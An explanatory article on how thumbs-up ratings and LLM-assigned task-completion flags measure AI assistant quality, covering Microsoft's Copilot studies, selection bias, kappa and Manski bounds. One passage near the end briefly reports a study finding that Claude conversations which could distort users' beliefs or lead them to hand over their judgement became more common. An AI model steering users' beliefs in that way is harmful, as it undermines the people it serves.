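# Thumbs-up ratings and task-completion rates as measures of AI assistant quality across kinds of work

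## What do a thumbs-up and a completed-task flag record?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot take requests in ordinary language, and people use them at work to draft emails, analyse figures, write code and make images. The companies that make them want to know how good that work is, and so do economists who study which jobs the technology can help with. Expert grading, in which people qualified in the field judge the finished product, is the most accurate measure, but it is slow and expensive, and it requires strangers to read private conversations.

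Companies and researchers therefore rely on two signals that are easy to collect. Many chat products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply, and some users click one. The other signal is the completion flag, which a language model, the user or the assistant itself sets to record that the assistant finished the user's task. Both are proxies for the quality of the work, which is hard to measure. *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), uses both signals to compare kinds of work in 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Bing Copilot, the company's free public chatbot.

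### One request, from prompt to log

Suppose a sales manager uploads a spreadsheet with two years of monthly sales for four regions and asks for a chart of growth by region. The assistant returns a line chart of total sales instead, so the manager asks for percentage growth, and the assistant redraws the chart. The new version looks right, but the assistant has read a blank cell for one region in March as zero, so that region's sales appear to collapse and then recover. The manager does not notice the error, pastes the chart into a slide and closes the window.

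The manager can rate either the first chart or the second with a thumb. Most likely she rates neither, and the log then looks the same whether she left pleased or annoyed. If she clicks thumbs-up under the second chart, the log records one positive mark on that reply but not the reason for it, which might be the look of the chart, the speed, or relief that the second attempt worked. The log also doesn't record the March error or the meeting the next day at which a colleague spots it.

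The completion flag is usually assigned later, without the manager's input. Tomlinson and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summarise the user's task in each conversation, explain in one sentence whether the chatbot completed it, and then label the task not complete, partially complete or complete. They counted only "complete" as a success. The sales chart conversation contains a request, a correction, a new chart and no further complaint, so "complete" would be a sensible label. But a classifier that receives only the text can't detect the blank cell, and the label doesn't record the wasted first attempt. Tomlinson and colleagues call the flag an "imperfect proxy" for true task completion.

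### The fractions and their units

In another invented example, users have 10,000 such conversations and rate 200 of them, 150 with a thumbs-up and 50 with a thumbs-down. A language model flags 8,000 of the 10,000 as complete.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback share | 150 conversations with a thumbs-up | 200 conversations with any thumb | 75% |
| Rating rate | 200 conversations with any thumb | 10,000 conversations | 2% |
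| Completion rate | 8,000 conversations with a positive flag | 10,000 conversations | 80% |

The 75% is the share of thumbs-up among the few users who clicked, and it excludes the 9,800 conversations that nobody rated. If people who click differ systematically from those who don't, selection bias makes the 75% a poor estimate of how many users overall were happy, and a larger sample doesn't remove that bias.

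A rating rate of 2% is realistic. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied Asta, a literature assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that fewer than 2% of its reports received a thumbs rating. They judged these ratings too sparse to be their main measure of success and instead counted clicks through to the cited papers. Products that ask users for a rating get more. An Alexa assistant for cooking and home repairs asked each user for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of the conversation. Users gave one in 16.7% of 30,000 conversations, according to Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*.

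The rate also depends on whether one counts conversations or messages. In the chatbot deployment behind *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 19% of conversations contained at least one thumb, but users rated only about 5% of the bot's messages (2.6% thumbs-up and 2.2% thumbs-down). A thumb normally applies to a single reply, but this depends on the design. The browser plugin in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) lets users rate a whole conversation or, in one chat interface, each reply as it arrives. To calculate the share of conversations rated positively from thumbs on replies, an analyst also needs a rule for conversations that contain both kinds. If the manager had clicked thumbs-down on the first chart and thumbs-up on the second, her conversation could count as positive, negative or neither.

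A completion flag usually covers the whole conversation, but the unit varies here too. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a Microsoft follow-up that uses early-2026 data from M365 Copilot, the company's assistant for businesses. It describes completion per work activity, a category of work from O\*NET, the US government's occupational database. On average, it found 1.68 such activities in what users were trying to do and 3.26 in what the assistant did. The sales conversation might therefore earn one flag for analysing data and another for preparing a visual display. The paper also calls its measures identical to those of the 2024 study, but that study's classifier gave one verdict per conversation, so comparing the two completion rates requires first establishing what each one counts.

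The choice of unit may affect the measured success rate considerably. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asks the model to judge whether it succeeded. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) puts success at 67% for conversations in the Claude app and 49% for requests that businesses send from their own software. Each business record is a single request and reply, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session. A record with only the manager's first request and first chart would count as a failure, even though the full conversation would pass. Businesses also send different work, so the difference in unit may not explain the whole 18-point gap.

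### Satisfaction, completion and quality

People use these signals to measure the user's satisfaction, whether the task was finished, and the quality of the result, but these don't always go together. In the sales example, the manager is satisfied and the task is finished, but the chart is wrong. A chart that is flawless only after six corrections leaves the user irritated. An assistant that declines to draw the chart until someone fills in the March figure has done careful work, but may get a thumbs-down and a "not complete".

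Usability research drew part of this distinction long before chatbots. The international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018, confirmed 2023), splits usability into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. A completion flag is meant to measure effectiveness, but in the sales example it captures completeness and misses accuracy. The standard also treats usability as an outcome of use that depends on the specified users, goals and circumstances, so a score on one kind of work is not a fixed property of the assistant.

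Users who finish a task tend to be more satisfied. Among the Alexa users, those who completed a recipe or repair gave a mean score of 4.17 out of 5, all those who started one gave 3.84, and those who never started one gave 3.05. The last score suggests that users who never started were rating something besides completion.

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues were working at AT&T on telephone agents, such as those that read out train times. Their *PARADISE* framework models user satisfaction as a weighted sum of task success and dialogue costs, such as the number of turns a caller takes to repair misunderstandings. Satisfaction scores come from a user survey, and linear regression on the survey answers gives the weights.

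To measure success they wrote out a key for each test call: departure city, arrival city, part of the day, departure time. They then compared the key with what caller and agent had actually conveyed to each other, using a statistic called kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the observed share of matches and P(E) is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when everything matches. In the worked example, agent A matches the key 79.5% of the time against a chance level of 7.9%, which gives a kappa of 0.777. Agent B's kappa is 0.555. Yet in a smaller set of sixteen callers, B's users are more satisfied, with a mean score of 3.5 against 2 for A's, because A's confirmation questions lead to 27 repair utterances per call, against 10 for B. The regression puts a weight of 0.40 on success and −0.78 on repairs. All these numbers are hypothetical and were chosen to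 illustrate the method, so they show that an agent with higher task completion can have less satisfied users, but not how often that happens.

Researchers later applied PARADISE to real systems for email, voice dialling and train schedules. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that it could predict users' ratings but could not tell different user groups apart. By 2021, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* was describing it mostly as a reference point for newer methods. Two of its features still matter for thumbs-up ratings and completed-task flags. Walker and colleagues hoped that kappa, by correcting for chance, would let them compare agents doing different tasks, much as one might want to compare writing with data analysis. They could compute kappa only because every call had an answer key, which the sales manager's request lacks. Even with a key, they conceded,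 their success measure gave no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train over a local one.

### Agreement, correlation and validity

Kappa now has a more general use, which is to measure how far two labellers agree beyond chance. Raw agreement overstates their consistency whenever one answer dominates. Suppose two people each mark 90 of 100 chart conversations as complete. If they marked at random in those proportions, they would agree on 82 of them on average (81 where both choose "complete" and one where neither does). If they actually agree on 86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22. The same happens with real labels. When Tomlinson and colleagues checked which work activities their software found in a conversation, people and software agreed well over 90% of the time, but kappa was about 0.40. Raw agreement was high because nearly every candidate activity plainly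 did not apply.

Agreement on the completion flag is even lower. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.25 between two people who labelled conversations for completion. People reading the same transcript often disagree about whether the task got done, which makes it hard to say what a correct flag would be. High agreement would not show that the flag is correct either, because two labellers who never open the spreadsheet will both pass the sales chart whether or not the chart is accurate.

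Correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no such tendency. Ferreira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between completing a task and the user's score, which is weak despite the tidy averages. Even a high correlation doesn't show that two quantities are close in value. If experts would pass 70% of an assistant's writing, 60% of its data analysis and 50% of its visual design, and the completion rates were 85%, 75% and 65%, the correlation would be 1 even though every completion rate was 15 points too high.

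Whether such a signal is good enough depends on the purpose, so its validity, meaning how well it measures what it is meant to measure, has to be judged separately for each use.

### What each use demands

The most demanding use of a completion rate is to state an absolute level of quality, such as "80% of our charts are good." This requires the rate to match what an expert would find, so wrongly passed and wrongly failed conversations must be rare or cancel out. Few people who publish these figures claim this. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's verdicts with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, mainly to test for "directional accuracy". They warn against taking any of their measures as exact, so their 67% figure does not establish that two thirds of tasks were done well.

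A completed-task flag can be inaccurate and still measure the difference between two versions of an assistant, provided its error is the same for both. If it runs 15 points too high for each version, the difference between them is still correct. Randomly assigning users to versions removes one large threat to this condition, which is that the two versions may have different kinds of users. A before-and-after comparison doesn't remove it. Completion among Bing Copilot users rose during 2024, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users improved by only 0 to 2%, while the change across the whole population was roughly three times as large and came from newcomers who used the chatbot differently. A team that had launched an upgrade in those months could easily have attributed the rise to it. Random assignment does not help if the upgrade changes the error itself, for instance by adding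 confident commentary under charts that are no more accurate than before.

Ranking kinds of work is also a relative claim, but a good deal riskier, because the error has to be similar across writing, data analysis and design, where the users, the requests and the ease of spotting a mistake all differ. Suppose experts would pass 50% of data analysis and 60% of visual design. If the completion rate is 20 points too high for data analysis, because errors in a calculation are easy to miss, and only 5 points too high for design, because a garbled label in an image is easy to see, the rates will be 70% for data analysis and 65% for design, which reverses the experts' ranking.

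Hicke and Tomlinson found evidence of one error that could vary in this way. They read public chatbot conversations that the classifier had marked incomplete, and many contained no concrete task; the user had typed only "Hi", for example. They came to treat the flag as partly a measure of how concrete the request was. Kinds of work that people approach with vague, exploratory questions may then score low however well the assistant handles them. Appel and colleagues report success rates of 78% for managing personal life and 61% for software development. Software may well be harder, but the 17-point gap measures that difference only if Claude judges both kinds of work equally strictly.

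## Which kinds of work scored well and badly in real use?

Bing Copilot users rated its help highest for writing, editing and research, and lowest for data analysis and visual design, which also had the lowest completion rates. Tomlinson and colleagues found this in two samples of about 100,000 conversations each, all with users in the United States between January and September 2024.

Every conversation had the same chance of selection for the first sample, so it represents what people used the chatbot for. The second sample was drawn the same way, but only from conversations with at least one thumbs rating. The first sample alone would have left very little to compare. If 2% of conversations were rated, it would contain about 2,000 rated conversations, and the score for an activity that appears in 1% of those would be based on 20.

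### What the user wants and what the chatbot does

A single conversation can involve two kinds of work. Someone who asks how to print a document is trying to operate office equipment, while the chatbot is training someone to use it. Tomlinson and colleagues label these separately, as the user goal and the AI action. Both are editing when a user asks for a spellcheck and the chatbot corrects the text, but in 40% of conversations the two had no activity in common.

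A score can mean something other than its label suggests. "Purchase goods or services" was 118 times as common among user goals as among AI actions. The chatbot hardly ever did the buying, so high ratings for this activity come from people who liked its help with their shopping. "Train others on operational procedures" was 18 times as common among AI actions as among user goals.

The labels come from O\*NET, which breaks occupations down into tasks and groups those tasks into broader activities. The researchers used a middle level with 332 activities because each of the 18,796 tasks at the bottom level is tied to an occupation, and they did not know the users' occupations. For example, a request for help with a Python script could match separate programming tasks for data scientists, web developers, database architects and about 30 other occupations. At the middle level, all of these tasks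 fall under "Program computer systems or production equipment".

### How a conversation gets its labels

The labelling has two stages. First, OpenAI's GPT-4o describes the user goal and the AI action in each conversation in the style of an O\*NET activity, with four rewordings of each. Another OpenAI model turns these descriptions and the 332 official activity names into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. The software uses the embeddings to rank the activities by similarity to the descriptions. Then GPT-4o goes through the whole ranking, 20 activities at a time, and labels each one as a match or not. A conversation can match several activities or none.

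If the sales manager's chart request counts as both data analysis and visual design, one thumbs-down from her lowers both scores. So when several data analysis and design activities have the lowest scores, those scores may come partly from the same conversations.

To check the labels, three of the researchers read 195 conversations without seeing the software's answers. For each side of a conversation, they judged whether 20 candidate activities applied, ten from the top of the similarity ranking and ten drawn at random from the next 90. They used 95 conversations to tune the prompts and kept the other 100 for a final test. On those 100, agreement (kappa) averaged about 0.51 between two people, not far above the 0.40 between people and software. Tomlinson and colleagues note that one can often argue convincingly either way about whether an activity applies.

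If GPT-4o mislabels conversations at random, it counts some design conversations as writing and some writing conversations as design. This pulls the two scores together, so the true gap would be wider than the measured one. But the errors may not be random. For example, if a user asks for a logo, the chatbot only describes one in words, and GPT-4o labels the AI action as providing information, the design score omits that failure.

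### The best and worst ratings

The researchers calculated the share of positive feedback for each activity in the second sample. They ranked only activities that appeared in at least 1% of the rated conversations, or roughly 1,000 conversations.

Of the 15 best-rated activities, six involve researching subjects such as health, law, culture and social policy, four involve evaluating or buying goods and services, and two involve writing and editing. Of the 15 worst-rated, five involve data analysis, such as processing data and calculating financial data, and five involve visual design, such as creating artistic designs and arranging displays.

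Every common activity had a positive feedback share of 50% or more, which Tomlinson and colleagues take as a sign that people found the chatbot helpful overall. For an individual activity, 50% is a low threshold, since it means as many raters were unhappy as happy. Large areas of work also have no score because the analysis includes only common activities. Of O\*NET's 37 broadest categories, 14 contain no common activity, including those for repairing equipment, operating vehicles and managerial work such as hiring and negotiation.

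Ratings for a few activities differed noticeably depending on whether the user or the chatbot was doing them. The two largest gaps were for giving support or encouragement and for advising on products or services. Users were happier when the chatbot helped them encourage or advise someone else than when it encouraged or advised them directly. This may be because helping a user encourage a friend often means drafting a message, and writing was rated well in general.

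### Where completion gives a different ranking

The completion rates come from the uniform sample, so they don't depend on which users leave ratings. The ranking is broadly similar to the one from thumbs-up ratings, with writing near the top and data analysis and visual design near the bottom. The main difference is at the top, where seven of the 15 activities with the highest completion rates involve explaining, advising or training.

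Part of this difference may come from which activities each ranking included. Tomlinson and colleagues ranked completion for every activity that made up at least 0.1% of chatbot use, but the cut-off for ratings was 1%. An advising activity could therefore rank near the top for completion and be missing from the ratings list because too few rated conversations involved it.

GPT-4o-mini's completion judgments could also favour explanations. An explanation appears in full in the transcript and can look finished whether or not the user understood it. With a chart or a logo, the model may not be able to see the product it has to judge. The high ranking of explaining and advising is therefore weaker evidence of good work than the high ranking of writing, which both measures support.

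### How much of the work the chatbot could do

A chatbot can complete a request that represents very little of someone's work. If a user asks what a mitochondrion is, a correct answer completes the request but covers only a tiny part of the work activity "Research biological or ecological phenomena". Editing a whole report, by contrast, covers much of the work of editing documents.

Tomlinson and colleagues call this third measure scope. For each conversation, GPT-4o estimates how much of an activity's work, across all occupations, the chatbot could do with the ability it showed in that conversation. The possible ratings are none, minimal, limited, moderate, significant and complete. An activity's scope is the share of its conversations rated moderate or higher.

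Writing and gathering information had high scope. Data analysis and visual design again had low scope, as did activities that depend on other people, such as conferring with clients or verifying personal information. Scope was consistently lower for AI actions than for user goals, so the chatbot could help with a larger part of people's work than it could do itself.

Scope correlated only loosely with completion, at 0.45 for user goals and 0.22 for AI actions. It correlated more strongly, at 0.64, with the logarithm of an activity's share of use. People seem to have used the chatbot for work it could do a large part of, even if it completed other work more reliably.

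The scope estimates are rough. Two people rating the same activity differed by about one step on average. GPT-4o differed from people by 1.06 steps for user goals and 1.23 for AI actions, while random answers would differ by 1.94. On an agreement index interpreted like kappa, GPT-4o scored 0, 0.35 and 0.49 against the three people on user goals.

### What the scores did to the ranking of occupations

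The purpose of all this was to estimate which occupations AI could affect most. For each occupation, Tomlinson and colleagues calculated an "AI applicability score":

score = Σ w × [f ≥ 0.0005] × c × s

The sum runs over the occupation's activities. For each activity, w is its share of the occupation's work, f is its share of chatbot use, c is its completion rate and s is its scope. The square bracket equals 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of chatbot use and 0 otherwise. The researchers calculated the score once for user goals and once for AI actions, then averaged the two. They used completion rates rather than thumbs-up ratings for c to avoid selection bias.

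A hypothetical job that is half editing and half visual design, both common on the chatbot, would score the maximum of 1 on usage alone. If editing has a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope of 0.6, and design has a completion rate of 0.6 and a scope of 0.4, the score is 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 0.39, with editing contributing more than twice as much as design.

For the same reason, real design occupations fell from the top 3% when ranked on usage alone to near the middle when completion and scope also counted. The figures for some broader occupation groups show where the loss occurred. Coverage is the share of a group's work made up of activities above the 0.05% threshold.

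| Occupation group | Coverage | Completion rate | Scope | Applicability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Mathematical science occupations | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Postsecondary teachers | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Computer occupations | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Art and design workers | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Architects, surveyors and cartographers | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
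| Construction trades workers | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Art and design workers tie for third place on coverage among more than 90 groups of workers, and their scope is about average, but they have the lowest completion rate of all. The completion flag therefore had a large effect on their published ranking, and any bias in how GPT-4o-mini judges images would directly affect it.

The contrast between writing and data analysis is much harder to see in the occupation figures. Data scientists have a completion rate of 0.86, slightly above writers and authors (0.84) and editors (0.82). Each figure is an average over many activities. Data scientists also write programs, explain results and advise colleagues, and higher rates for that work can offset a low rate for analysing data.

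Construction trades have the highest completion rate of any group in the table, and the rate for dredge operators is 0.99. These rates cover only the few activities from such jobs that people brought to a chatbot, which can't do the physical work. Coverage is therefore small, and for dredge operators it rounds to zero. The requests people choose to make may also be the easiest part of a job.

Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare occupations, because the absolute numbers depend heavily on the share of chatbot use an activity must make up to count. Almost no workers have half of their work covered at a threshold of 1%, but almost all do at 0.01%. The ranking of occupations hardly changes between the two thresholds.

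The researchers also had no data on what happened after the conversations, such as whether the work was useful or anyone's job changed. Microsoft's follow-up note, *Applicability vs. job displacement*, adds that O\*NET leaves out much of what makes work good. It may list "writing reports", for example, but not the judgement and expertise that a good report requires. Writing could therefore score highly on Bing Copilot even if an expert would reject the reports.

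### Evidence from after 2024

The newest conversations in the Bing Copilot study date from September 2024, so its rates describe the models of that year. Counts and colleagues repeated much of the analysis on M365 Copilot Chat in February 2026, using 105,000 conversations from business users around the world. They classified completion and scope for each activity, but they used the results only as inputs to the applicability score and published no completion rates by activity.

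Those scores are high compared with the 2024 data, in which the highest score for any single occupation was 0.49, for interpreters and translators. Computer and mathematical jobs have 0.64, while administrative support jobs and art, design and media jobs both have 0.55. The higher scores don't by themselves show that the assistant had become much better at design.

The score doesn't support that conclusion, because it is the product of coverage, completion rate and scope. Values of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.76 give about 0.55, but so do 0.95, 0.65 and 0.89. In the second case, the assistant would fail to complete more than a third of the tasks. The job family also combines designers with journalists and public relations specialists, whose work had much better scores in 2024, so the writers may account for most of the 0.55.

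The definition of scope is also uncertain. Counts and colleagues define it in one place as the share of conversations rated "significant" or higher, but beside their formula as the share rated "moderate" or higher. The second definition is less strict and matches the 2024 study. No one checked the labels against these business conversations, because privacy rules barred people from reading them. For validation, they cite the earlier tests on Bing Copilot.

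The 2026 data do show which kinds of work people bring to the assistant. Editing written materials made up 22% of user goals, and creating visual designs or displays about 2%. In a separate sample of prompts, data analysis made up 1.5%. So business users mostly used the assistant for the kind of work that had scored well in 2024. The small shares for design and data analysis don't show that the assistant was still bad at them, because people may use other tools for that work, and the samples exclude what Copilot does directly inside a document or spreadsheet.

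Counts and colleagues also compare their results with OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*. Writing is the most common use of both assistants at work, and technical help makes up 14% of use on M365 Copilot and 10% on ChatGPT. The comparison covers only what people ask for, not how well either assistant does it.

Another Microsoft study, *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction*, measured satisfaction without thumbs ratings. A language model used a 20-question rubric to score satisfaction in each conversation and labeled the user's expertise in the topic, from novice to expert. The study grouped 45,000 Bing Chat users from May 2024 by how active they were. Grouping them by kind of work as well would help explain the 2024 ratings, since data analysis might have scored badly partly because the people who asked for it knew more and expected more.

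Appel and colleagues publish Claude's success rates by kind of task, but the two quoted earlier, for managing personal life and for software development, don't isolate data analysis or visual design. We also can't compare them directly with the Bing Copilot rates to see how much assistants have improved since 2024, because Claude was the judge.

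## Who leaves ratings, and how far can that distort the score?

Suppose the people who rate Bing Copilot are mostly pleased users after writing tasks but mostly annoyed users after data analysis. Its ratings will then be higher for writing, even if users overall like it equally for both.

### How clicking habits change the score

Let q be the fraction of users who are satisfied, a the fraction of satisfied users who leave a rating, and b the fraction of dissatisfied users who do. Assume that satisfied raters always click thumbs-up and dissatisfied raters always click thumbs-down. Thumbs-up conversations are then a fraction qa of the total and thumbs-down conversations a fraction (1 − q)b, which gives

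positive feedback share = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose writing and data analysis have 10,000 conversations each, and 80% of users are satisfied in both. In writing, 2% of users rate, whether satisfied or not. The 8,000 satisfied users leave 160 thumbs-up and the 2,000 dissatisfied users leave 40 thumbs-down, so 80% of ratings are thumbs-up. In data analysis, 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users rate. They leave 80 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, so the thumbs-up share is 57%, which is 23 points lower than in writing only because dissatisfied users were more likely to rate than satisfied ones.

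The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. If S is the positive feedback share, then

S / (1 − S) = q / (1 − q) × a / b

The distortion depends only on the ratio a/b, so low rating rates alone don't distort the share. If a/b is the same for two kinds of work, the share ranks them correctly even if a and b are not equal, although it may be too high or too low for each.

The log records how many conversations have a rating and how many of those ratings are positive. These two numbers aren't enough to calculate a/b, because there are three unknowns. Comparing rating rates between kinds of work doesn't help either. If 1% of satisfied and 6% of dissatisfied data analysis users had left ratings, there would be 200 ratings, the same number as for writing, but 40% of them would be positive.

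### The range without assumptions

Suppose 2% of users rate and 80% of them approve, so approving raters are 1.6% of all users. Overall satisfaction could then be anywhere from 1.6%, if every user who didn't rate was dissatisfied, to 99.6%, if they were all satisfied. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who developed the approach. The gap between them always equals the share of users who didn't rate, here 98 percentage points.

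We can't rule out 1.6% satisfaction from the ratings alone, although nobody believes that figure. Any narrower range therefore depends on an assumption about the users who left no rating.

The strongest such assumption is a = b, meaning that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click. It gives a single figure, 80%. Anyone who reads the positive feedback share as the satisfaction rate is assuming this, usually without saying so. A weaker assumption is that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to click as satisfied ones, which puts satisfaction between 80% and 99.6%. If satisfied users are more likely to click, it lies between 1.6% and 80%. If the direction is unknown but neither group is more than three times as likely to click as the other, the range is 57% to 92%.

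### Who clicks, and why

Published rating rates are low enough to leave plenty of room for bias. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant used by Google's developers. They sampled 372 people who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. These developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). This is close to the rate for the Asta literature assistant, even though the developers were regular users. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation among developers to interrupt their work.

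Conversation length could also make a and b differ. Conversations in which a language model judged the developers' messages to be negative in tone ran to about ten turns, while those judged positive ran to about six. If every reply had the same 0.6% chance of a rating, 5.8% of the negative conversations and 3.5% of the positive ones would get at least one. With 80% of users satisfied, the positive feedback share would be 71%, because unhappy users would have more chances to leave a rating. The real effect may be smaller or larger, since the developers' ratings came in clusters and tone is only a rough guide to satisfaction.

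How often people leave ratings also depends on the kind of conversation. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that only about 0.1% of messages get one, and that hearts are concentrated in conversations involving bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. The chatbot may have been especially good at these things, but a heart is also a more natural reply to a kind message than to a correct spreadsheet formula, and the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

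Many dissatisfied users leave without giving feedback, which would bias the thumbs-up share upwards. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when an assistant goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users who regularly used assistants for complex work, and the other five, including school teachers and retirees, mostly asked simpler questions. Most of the experienced users said they reword the request or send it again. If that fails, they start a new chat, try a different model or do the job themselves. The inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, and some had not known that they could give feedback.

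From the interviews, the researchers derived four barriers:

- **Common ground:** the assistant drifts away from the goal, and the user abandons the conversation instead of steering it back.
- **Verifiability:** checking the answer takes too much effort, so the user settles for a quick look.
- **Communication:** the user can't put into words what is wrong, and the assistant doesn't ask.
- **Informativeness:** the assistant does too much or too little, and the user replies with something as thin as "try again".

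These barriers concern written corrections. A thumb requires no words, so difficulty in explaining a fault should reduce thumb ratings less than it reduces comments, but abandonment affects both. The barriers may vary with the work. One participant found it hard to describe what was wrong with the positions in a visualization, while others had to check whether the papers an assistant cited existed. Sixteen interviews are too few to measure how often any of this happens, but they give reason to doubt that the angriest users are the ones who leave ratings.

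A monthly thumbs-up figure could also rise or fall because different people are leaving ratings, even if the assistant stays the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at Claude conversations with user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over their own judgement became more common. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any particular model, partly because the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

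### Light users, heavy users and WildChat

People who use an assistant often may be more likely to know where the rating buttons are and to care about improving it. If they do rate more, which is uncertain, the ratings will reflect a group that differs from typical users. Hicke and Tomlinson show how much frequent users can differ. They sorted nearly 12,000 Bing Copilot users by how many days they were active over six months of 2024, with light users active on up to 10 days and heavy users on 26 or more.

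Heavy users had higher completion rates for most kinds of request. The advantage was 19.3 percentage points for summaries, 7.9 for analysis, 4.6 for generating text and 0.3 for creating images. For website navigation, their completion rate was 4.8 points lower.

This unevenness could distort a comparison between kinds of work. Suppose heavy users have 30% of the conversations but leave 60% of the ratings, and approval rises in step with completion. Their extra weight would raise the score for summaries by 0.3 × 19.3, or about 6 points, and the score for images by only 0.1, even if the quality of neither changed. Heavy users' completion advantage may come partly from their more concrete requests, so its effect on approval could be smaller.

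Heavy and light users also brought different kinds of work. Professional writing and editing made up 2.4% of heavy users' conversations and 1.0% of light users', while travel made up 1.2% and 3.2%, respectively. People who became heavy users already showed these differences in their early conversations.

Researchers without access to a company's logs often use WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their chats. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it over-represents "power users". Even among WildChat's light users, programming accounts for 14.5% of conversations and creative writing for 21.6%, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among light users of Bing Copilot. Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, WildChat is closer to Bing Copilot's heavy users than to its light users, both in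 types of request (0.26 versus 0.34) and in subject matter (0.19 versus 0.28).

Grading WildChat conversations avoids the bias of thumbs ratings but introduces another, because WildChat's users differ from ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that written feedback appeared in 3.9% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. That figure comes from WildFeedback, a dataset that draws on WildChat, so ordinary users may comment at a different rate.

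### Did Microsoft's raters have unusual conversations?

Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that some users or tasks may attract more ratings. They also compared the completion rate for each work activity in the sample of rated conversations with its rate in the uniform sample. The two sets of rates had a correlation above 0.9, with common activities weighted more heavily.

The high correlation rules out selection strong enough to greatly change how the activities rank by completion. If people had rated writing mainly when it failed and data analysis mainly when it succeeded, writing would have ranked lower in the rated sample, and the correlation would have been much weaker. The correlation is also good evidence that rated conversations can be used to rank activities by completion.

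The check is much weaker evidence about approval. Completion rates could still have been uniformly lower in the rated sample. More importantly, the check compares completion flags, which are only loosely related to whether users are happy. The earlier data analysis example shows what the check can miss. Suppose the 10,000 conversations divide as follows, with satisfied users again rating 1% of their conversations and dissatisfied users rating 3%.

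| Completion flag | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6,800 | 1,200 | 68 | 36 |
| Not complete | 1,200 | 800 | 12 | 24 |

The completion rate is 80% overall and 74% (104 of 140) among rated conversations. Approval is 80% overall and 57% among raters. Rated conversations therefore understate approval by 23 points, but their completion rate is only 6 points below the overall rate. The correlation between satisfaction and completion in this table is 0.25, similar to the 0.28 that Tomlinson and colleagues found between a thumbs-up and the completion flag in single conversations.

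Shifts of 6 points would hardly affect the check. Suppose completion rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across activities, and a random half of the activities have the 6-point drop while the others have none. The correlation between the two samples would still be about 0.96. It would be even higher if the drop mainly affected activities with low completion rates, such as data analysis and visual design. The published figure is therefore compatible both with no bias in approval and with a bias large enough to create much of the gap between writing and data analysis.

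Tomlinson and colleagues also mention that people who do some kinds of work may be more critical. This is a separate problem from selection. If financial analysts are harder to please than people writing birthday messages, q itself is lower for data analysis, and even a survey that every user answered would give data analysis a lower score for work of the same quality.

### Asking, weighting and testing assumptions

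The most direct remedy is to survey a random sample of users. Suppose a company asks 500 users of one feature, 300 answer, and 75% of those approve. Satisfaction among all 500 must then lie between 45% and 85%, depending on the views of the 200 who didn't answer. That 40-point range is still wide, but a 2% rating rate leaves a 98-point range, however many ratings the company collects.

Many users don't leave a rating even when asked. The Alexa cooking and repair assistant asked everyone for a score, but five in six conversations ended without one. Small studies can get much higher response rates. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations among 11 users, or 86.5%, with individual users ranging from 67% to 100%. One form could cover several conversations, so the true response rate may have been higher. But these trial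 participants knew that the researchers wanted their feedback, which gave them a reason to respond that users of a public chatbot don't have.

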